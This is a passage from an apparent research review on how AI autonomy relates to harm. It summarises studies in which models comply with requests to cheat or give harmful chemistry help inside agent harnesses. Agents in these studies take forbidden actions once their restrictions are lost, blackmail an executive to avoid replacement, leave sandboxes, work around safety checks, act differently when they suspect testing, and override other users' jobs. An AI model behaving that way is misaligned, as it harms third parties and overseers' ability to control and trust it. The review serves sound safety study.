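Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made people 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional topics raised that inclination by 7.5 points compared with political ones. They also raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points. However, this measure included acting on the chatbot's advice, and people have more chances to act on advice about their own lives than on a discussion of government policy.

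Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version. Kirk and colleagues rated the warmth of 100 leading models and found that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than this version, but that models were getting warmer each year. Participants gradually found the warm versions less engaging but became sadder about parting with them. Among participants, 23% came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependency. A month with a warm chatbot did not measurably improve or harm emotional or social health.

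The chatbot could only talk, so its autonomy was the same in every condition. Changing its manner and the topic changed how attached people became, so attachment doesn't require the shared work that defines Level 3. A memory of earlier conversations, which a working partner would need, made little difference to most outcomes. These results fit Mitchell and colleagues' remark that even the simplest systems can seem humanlike. Collaboration could still have an additional effect, which researchers could test by giving the same chatbot to people who only talk to it and people who also complete a project with it.

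Keeping a product at a lower autonomy level is therefore a poor way to prevent attachment. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often arises by accident, when someone asks a general-purpose assistant for help with a task and the conversation becomes personal. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had open-ended conversations with an AI every day for a month became more eager to discuss personal matters with AI and less eager to discuss them with people.

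AI may affect people's social lives even if they never become attached to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked their access to more than 30 services. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Loneliness still fell 0.10 standard deviations further in the 14-day group, who also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

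Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. Only 8% of the written answers mentioned this, and 42% described little or no change in social life. The effects are small, and people who knew they were giving up AI may have expected to feel more sociable. The experiment also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most attached users. But if the result holds, ordinary advisory use harms people's social lives because they ask AI questions they used to ask each other. Heavier daily users did not benefit more from stopping, which is another reason not to treat Fang and colleagues' correlation as proof that more use causes more loneliness.

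### Learning with an AI assistant

When an AI answers questions that a colleague would otherwise have answered, it may also do the part of the job from which people learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

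The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. That is 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give 17%. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how the library behaves. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second program, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

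Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six styles of use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then gradually handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
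| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Averaging these scores gives about 69% for the 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts and 33% for the 12 who mainly had AI write or debug their code. Given the gap between the groups with and without AI, the programmers without AI must have averaged close to 69% too. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn as much as they would without it.

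But the programmers chose their own styles. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or better at learning new libraries, and might have done well on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the highest score comes from two people. An experiment that assigned programmers either to ask for explanations or to hand over the task would show how much the style itself matters.

How much code the AI wrote doesn't explain the scores well. The two people who scored 86% had the AI write their code, much as the group that scored 39% did, but then asked questions about the code. The people who did worst wrote more of the code themselves and used the AI to solve their problems. If the styles do cause the difference, learning depends more on whether people work out what the code does than on who writes it.

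The experiment compared no AI (Level 0) with an assistant that wrote code on request, which Morris and colleagues would put at Level 2. People learned less with the assistant, so de-skilling, in the sense of never gaining a skill, can occur in advisory use. The experiment didn't test whether it begins at Level 1, where the table places it. Testing that would require a simpler tool, such as one that only completes lines or flags errors.

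De-skilling may also get worse as AI takes over more of the work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people can delegate a task to an agent without thinking through a series of questions, but their experiment included no agent. The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as they could and were tested immediately afterwards. A programmer who uses a library for months may catch up. The experiment also didn't test whether experts lose skills they already have, which researchers have studied among doctors.

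*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed working programmers, who said that with AI they read less documentation, step through code less often to see what it does, talk problems through with colleagues less, and more often lose track of what their code should do. They reported finding and fixing about as many bugs as before. These are self-reports, but the habits they describe losing would help someone check an agent's work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed far fewer of an agent's silent defects than advanced programmers did, so a generation that learned less from its early work might supervise agents badly.

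### Telling a machine to cheat

The clearest experimental evidence that delegation itself changes behavior concerns honesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which people see a die roll, report it and receive one cent for each point they report. Nothing stops them from reporting a six every time. For the ten rolls in this experiment, honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but earlier research found that behavior in such games predicts real misconduct, such as dodging fares on public transport.

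In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or have a machine report them. There were three ways of instructing the machine.

| Who reports, and how | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows explicit rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
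| A machine that learns from examples | Choose one of three sets of training data: honest, partly dishonest or always six | about 50% |
| A machine with a broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the shares of delegators who were honest were almost the same as in the first study.

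Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable cheating feels. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the machine to work out how to increase it. They compare this with a real pricing program for landlords that unlawfully fixed prices and that its makers advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

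The dial probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time. A person who chose the second setting may have seen it as a compromise between two reasonable-sounding goals, not as lying. The main findings held when the researchers renamed the ends of the dial and when they used the reported rolls instead of the categories honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest. Neither check shows what people thought the middle settings meant.

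### Why this is close to a test of delegation

Most evidence about autonomy and harm compares different systems, users and tasks. The first study instead randomly assigned people to delegate or not, and everyone saw the same rolls and could earn the same amount. The machines in both studies were very simple programs that could only adjust the reported numbers, so their capability can't explain the results.

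The cleanest comparison is between people who reported their own rolls and people who wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. Both groups had to specify every false number, but honesty was 95% in the first group and about 75% in the second, a difference the researchers had not expected. Having a machine make the report was apparently enough to make some people cheat.

The further drop to 15% has a different cause. Once instructed, all three machines reported without the participant's involvement, so they would have much the same autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale. They differed in how much the participant could leave unsaid. In practice, autonomy and vague instructions tend to go together, because people give an autonomous agent a goal instead of a list of steps. But a company could reduce the temptation without reducing the agent's autonomy, for example by making users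 state which methods are acceptable.

Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language, which falls between writing a rule and setting a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. Participants classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than they asked the human. When Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simulated tax return, people told AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

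The temptation therefore comes mainly from delegating, whether to a person or to a machine. Economists had found a similar effect before language models existed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose someone else to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose whoever would give least, and donations fell.

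### Obedient agents

AI differed from people much more in how it responded to the instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll game and paid them for following their instructions. They gave the same instructions to the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Both the people and the models overwhelmingly followed requests for honesty.

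Human agents asked to cheat fully complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the die-roll and tax experiments, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax experiment, where unpaid tax reduced a donation to the Red Cross. The gap remained when the researchers gave the models the instructions written for people and gave people the instructions written for models. A company that replaces a human assistant with an AI that does whatever it is told loses the safeguard of the assistant's conscience.

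The researchers then tried to restore the safeguard by adding warnings. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness. A more specific warning described inaccurate reports of die rolls as dishonest, and the strictest prohibited misreporting "under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in a company's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request.

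In the die-roll game, all six combinations made GPT-4 refuse most requests for full cheating. The three newer models still usually cheated unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's request. That combination also worked best in the tax experiment, where milder warnings in the same place were enough to make every model except Llama mostly honest. A company would find it hard to rely on the strict prohibition because it would have to foresee each kind of cheating and add a separate ban to users' requests. A general reminder in the background instructions would be much easier to apply, but it reduced cheating less.

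These models are now old, and developers may have trained their successors to refuse more often. The compliance rates are therefore weaker evidence about current agents than the finding about people, which came from experiments with simple programs and doesn't depend on any particular model.

### The harm that the table leaves out

Morris and colleagues' table has no entry for a user who does something wrong through an AI. Most of the harms it lists affect the user (such as over-trust and attachment) or society as a whole (such as job losses). The closest entry is misalignment at Level 5, but in these experiments the models usually did exactly what their users wanted. An agent that is better at working out and carrying out its user's wishes would make this problem worse, and those harmed, such as a charity that loses a donation, have no say in the agent's settings.

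If a future version of the table included this effect, its onset, based on the die-roll results, would be the start of agentic use, where people first hand over a task and leave the machine to finish it. The machines that produced the effect, however, were far less capable than any chatbot. Nobody has yet run the same game at several levels of supervision, such as one where a person must approve each false report before the machine submits it. Approving a lie might feel much like telling one. If so, approval requests would protect other people from the user, as well as protecting the user from the agent.

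Köbis and colleagues expect people to delegate more often because delegating to an AI is quick and cheap, so the total amount of cheating could grow even if each act of delegation became no more dishonest. However, a machine's records may make misconduct easier to prove. In the third study, participants tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, and 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future.

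Delegation can also make people behave better. In the collective risk dilemma, players contribute to a shared fund and may lose what they have kept if the group falls short of a target. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people acted more in the group's interest when artificial agents played for them. Players in this game have a selfish reason to want the group to succeed, whereas in the die-roll game only the researchers lose money. Whether delegation leads to harm therefore depends partly on what the delegator stands to gain.

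## Tests of the same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Researchers can separate autonomy from capability by testing the same model first on its own and then inside an agent's harness. The model's training is the same in both tests, so any difference in behavior must come from the harness.

This comparison is informative only for things that both a chatbot and an agent can do, such as answering a question they should refuse. A chatbot without tools can't delete files, so a higher rate of unauthorized deletion among agents would be unsurprising.

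### Harmful requests with and without a harness

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four OpenAI models alone and inside five harnesses built for research in chemistry, biology and drug discovery. They gave each system 50 requests that openly asked for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful, submitting each request three times. The table shows the share of requests for which automated judges found harmful help in at least one of the three answers.

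| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| In STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| In CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| In ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| In Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| In DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Three of the harnesses made GPT-5.2 much more compliant, and the other two made little or no difference. STELLA didn't raise compliance for any model, and no harness raised it for GPT-6-Luna. With only 50 requests, each request counts for two percentage points, so small changes mean little. The large increases remain when each system gets one try instead of three. On a single try, GPT-5.2 complied with 1.3% of requests on its own and 50% in DrugAgent.

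Changes in scientific ability don't explain the differences in compliance. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. STELLA raised the model's score without making it more compliant, while DrugAgent lowered its score and made it far more compliant.

In DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna's rate of explicit refusals fell from 46% to 9%, although harmful answers didn't become more common. Some of the answers that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been failed attempts to help, and Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors won't remain a reliable safeguard as models improve. Their automated attack to get around the safeguards succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-6-Luna alone but on 8% to 30% in the five harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

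### What else a harness changes

A harness can give a model more independence, but it also changes the model's instructions, adds text to its input and may call it several times to answer one request. Lee and colleagues compared complete harnesses, so their results don't show which of these changes made the models more compliant.

Lee and colleagues also switched off parts of two harnesses and repeated the automated attack. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 54% of requests to the complete STELLA, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. For Biomni, it succeeded on 56% with tools and 60% without. The rate for the model alone was 2%, so most of the increase remained without the tools. This suggests that instructions, added text or repeated calls matter more than the ability to act. For instance, a harness prompt that describes the model as an expert chemist might make a harmful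 request look like routine work. Lee and colleagues treat these tests as exploratory because the parts of a harness depend on each other. STELLA, for example, kept its code interpreter because it needs one to produce its final answer.

The harnesses also may not have changed the autonomy level. In every condition, somebody asked a question and the AI answered it, as a consultant would at Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence that safety tests of a model don't necessarily apply to an agent built on it, but weak evidence that autonomy makes a model less safe.

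### When an agent loses its restrictions

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same independence but different information about their limits. An agent on a long task eventually accumulates more text than its model can read at once, so the harness replaces older text with a summary. The summary may keep the goal but leave out what the agent must not do.

In one scenario, an agent had to prepare to return a faulty online service to an earlier version of its software, then wait for a manager's approval. When the summary left out the approval requirement, the agent made the change itself in all 25 runs.

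The researchers, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested five models: GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.3-flash and Hy4-preview. In 1,200 runs on six simulated office and technical tasks, they varied three factors independently:

- whether the task was urgent
- whether the agent's restrictions survived in the text it could read
- whether the software made a forbidden action available

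The agent always had a permitted way to proceed, and the researchers counted a violation only if a forbidden action took effect.

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions kept | 0% | 9% |
| Restrictions lost | 0% | 55% |

The violation rates of zero follow from the design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. Limiting access therefore works even if the agent no longer has its instructions. Urgency mattered less than the other two factors, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% when the restrictions were missing and a forbidden action was available.

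Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new urgent tasks, each with a forbidden action available. Agents that had lost their restrictions committed violations in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the restrictions and changed nothing else, the agents committed no violations in another 250 runs. On four of these tasks, agents with a summary that left out the restrictions had a violation rate of 87%, while agents with a summary that kept them committed no violations, so summarizing itself was not the problem.

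Restoring a lost restriction made agents behave safely again on the ten new tasks. But it isn't a complete safeguard, because on the original six tasks agents violated restrictions they could still read in 9% of the runs where they had the chance.

It is less clear whether the other violations count as misalignment. The agents did something their operators had forbidden, but they no longer had any record of the ban. A new employee with the same incomplete notes might also restore the service without asking, though a cautious one might check first. The models differed in this respect, with violation rates on the ten new tasks without restrictions ranging from 30% for Hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7.

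Autonomy could still contribute indirectly, because an agent that works alone for longer needs more summaries and nobody is there to notice if a rule disappears. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers removed the restrictions on purpose.

### Misaligned agents in the laboratory

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a well-known early set of tests in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Models from several companies worked as email agents in fictional businesses, and some blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Ying and colleagues point out that tests with such a built-in conflict make it hard to tell whether an agent would also break its limits during ordinary work. The models Anthropic tested are also several generations old.

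In tests from November 2026, Anthropic ran its agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems, which it had deliberately weakened. The misbehavior in these tests was less dramatic. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company reported how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

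| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The rates varied more than tenfold between models in similar tests, so autonomy alone doesn't determine the risk. Mythos 5.2 had the lowest rate of the three, although Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so greater capability doesn't necessarily raise the risk. The most likely explanation is a difference in training, but the rates alone can't confirm this.

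Autonomy and access still matter, because a chatbot without tools couldn't have used the files, but the model affects how often this kind of misalignment happens. Models often suspect that researchers are testing them, and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Its low rate may partly reflect better behavior when it thinks it is being tested, so the rate is weaker evidence of how it acts in ordinary use.

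The results also depend heavily on the test. When Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic's general automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The 39% comes from a narrower test that gave the model an opportunity to leave its sandbox. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model also went well beyond its limits in a July evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, where it submitted malicious code on the software platform GitHub under fake identities.

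*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four tests of agent safety and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models in the same order. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). We can therefore learn little about which agents are more dangerous by comparing Anthropic's 39% with Tencent's 62%.

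Much of the newer evidence of misalignment involves models using unwanted methods rather than pursuing unwanted goals. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The agents in Tencent's experiment also stuck to their assigned tasks. The blackmail tests are closer to the more alarming case of an AI with its own goals, but their scenarios put the model under unusual pressure.

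### One agent or a team

Companies also combine agents into teams, and a team can behave differently from a single agent even if every agent in it is equally autonomous and runs on the same model.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient.

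No program could meet both the 95% target and the $100,000 budget for the 100 patients in the test. Of those patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, which alone costs $108,000. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the experiment. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

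The results were different on a second job, in which agents had to write a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. More capable models therefore don't always make worse teams, and a company can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its behavior as a single agent.

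Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also observe in groups of people. Each programmer agent concentrated on its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, find that it would harm patients, or try to fix the harm once they found it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

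This adjustment relies on correlations, and it worked less well for the news recommender, where the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The attempts to fix the teams are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the changes directly. In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote a document that set out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. With every model, this brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the recommender, it closed most of the gap except with Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

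Other remedies didn't reliably work, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, so the benefit of a safety lead probably comes from making one agent responsible. All the experiments used Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may respond differently.

### Agents that work for different people

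The nine agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. It compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could message each other. The 77 scenarios covered four settings, and the table gives results for three of those settings as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

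| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers try to merge their code before a deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic, with medical details arriving over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
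| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the test was whether the final order or booking met a particular request from one person. A single agent did so about twice as often as a team.

The causes differed between settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group booking setting, agents often confirmed the order too early. In at least 94% of completed runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached the text that agent was working from in only 47% to 67%.

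The remedies differed too. Adding a lead agent improved the use of the computing budget at every team size. But for group bookings, letting only a lead agent confirm the order worked about as well as running the task again. Blocking confirmation until the agent had read all its messages helped more, rescuing 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams improved from 71% to 95% when the researchers gave every agent stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, which was better than the single agent's 84%.

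The results depended on the model as well as the arrangement. When agents shared the computing budget, those based on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent can therefore improve the group's result while treating individual users badly, and a single score for the whole group would not show this.

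Even a trivial difference between agents can change how a group behaves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents decided how to use a shared resource. Giving each agent a different number in its prompt raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.0 to 7.3 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.3 with another, but made no significant difference with two other models. Identical agents with identical information may all make the same choice, and giving each a different number may be enough to make their choices differ.

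The mapping leaves out risks of this kind because it links harms to an AI's level of autonomy, not to the number of AIs or how they divide the work. Lower autonomy wouldn't necessarily prevent these risks. For example, a person who approves an agent's restaurant order may see nothing wrong with it, because the message that would have changed the order hasn't arrived yet.

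## Usage records and field observation

Experiments can show that a harm is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens when people use AI for their own purposes. AI companies hold the records of that use, and in 2026 Anthropic published several analyses of its records. One scored almost a million actions by AI agents for autonomy and risk, and another looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million chatbot conversations. A team in Poland used hospital records to find out whether doctors who had worked with AI became worse at working without it.

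### A million actions, scored for risk and autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The calls came from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude read the context of each call and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores for each cluster.

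Most actions had low risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Only a few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. The table shows nine of Anthropic's examples of high-risk or high-autonomy clusters.

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing security by stealing credentials, disguised as ordinary development | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary software features | 8.0 | 6.0 |
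| Checking automatically that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies and giving safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who ask for them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

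Risk can evidently depend more on what an agent handles than on how independently it works. The health checks on computer systems were among the most independent actions but scored barely above the minimum for risk. They are a real-world counterpart to Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent. Retrieving a patient's records scored four times as high for risk, although the agent was mostly doing what somebody had asked.

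These examples come from the extremes, however, so they can't show how strongly risk and autonomy are correlated across all the clusters. The risk score also measures how bad the consequences would be if an action went wrong, not how often that happens. Autonomy may mainly affect how often actions go wrong, because nobody is there to catch the mistake.

People also decide how much autonomy to allow. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* watched their agents more or less closely depending on the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. If people keep dangerous work under close supervision, actions with both high risk and high autonomy will be rare, even if autonomy makes such work much more dangerous.

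The scores are also rough, because Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each number. The company treats them as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. It often can't tell whether an action was real. It believes many of the attempts to steal data were security tests, and it doesn't know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through. The trades' risk score of 2.2 looks low if the money was real.

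Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Programmers can test code before they release it and can usually restore an earlier version, so the low average risk may be due more to the nature of programming than to the level of autonomy. Counting individual calls also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, such as those that involve repeated edits to a file.

Data from outside Anthropic suggest that agents are gaining more power to change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Among the tools with download records, those that change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't prove that anybody used the tools. Stein also points out that an agent's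 autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on its tools, so the increase is evidence of wider access but not necessarily of more autonomy.

### How closely people watch their agents

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was only processing a message that a person had written. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

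People who are involved in an agent's work don't always make independent judgements. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts chose, 86% of the time, the option their agent had been randomly assigned to favor. People also may not have time to check everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their work week to read all their agents' output.

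The autonomy study examined how people supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default at the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

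Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. They move from approving each step ("in the loop") to letting the agent run and intervening when something needs correcting ("on the loop"). The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

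Many of the interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case experience didn't change them.

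The records give some evidence that the autonomy users give an agent depends on more than the model's capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was gradual, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that users were giving the agent more freedom partly for other reasons, such as growing trust, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, in which case better models would also produce a gradual increase.

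### More autonomy with fewer harmful actions

Later figures suggest that approval requests offer less protection than the 73% implies. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and 25% of sessions began with the requests switched off. The high approval rate could be reasonable in itself, since most commands are harmless. However, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped a clearly dangerous command that the company had slipped into their work. People examined plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval.

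Anthropic's alternative to manual approval, called auto mode, has software check each action and block the risky ones, so the agent asks its user for approval less often. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the opposite of what we would expect if harm always rose with autonomy.

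But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or more skill. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in one mode than the other. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the software checked actions better than people did, which would mean the quality of the check matters more than whether a person makes it.

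Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This split makes it harder to give a session a single autonomy level, and fits Parasuraman and colleagues' separate scales better.

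The same study shows why successful autonomous sessions are weak evidence that autonomy is safe. An instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject, 28% to 33% of sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15% among novices. If knowledgeable people both delegate more and get better results, autonomy will look safer in the records than it would be for everyone else. The study didn't measure what happened to the work afterwards.

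### Which conversations put people at risk

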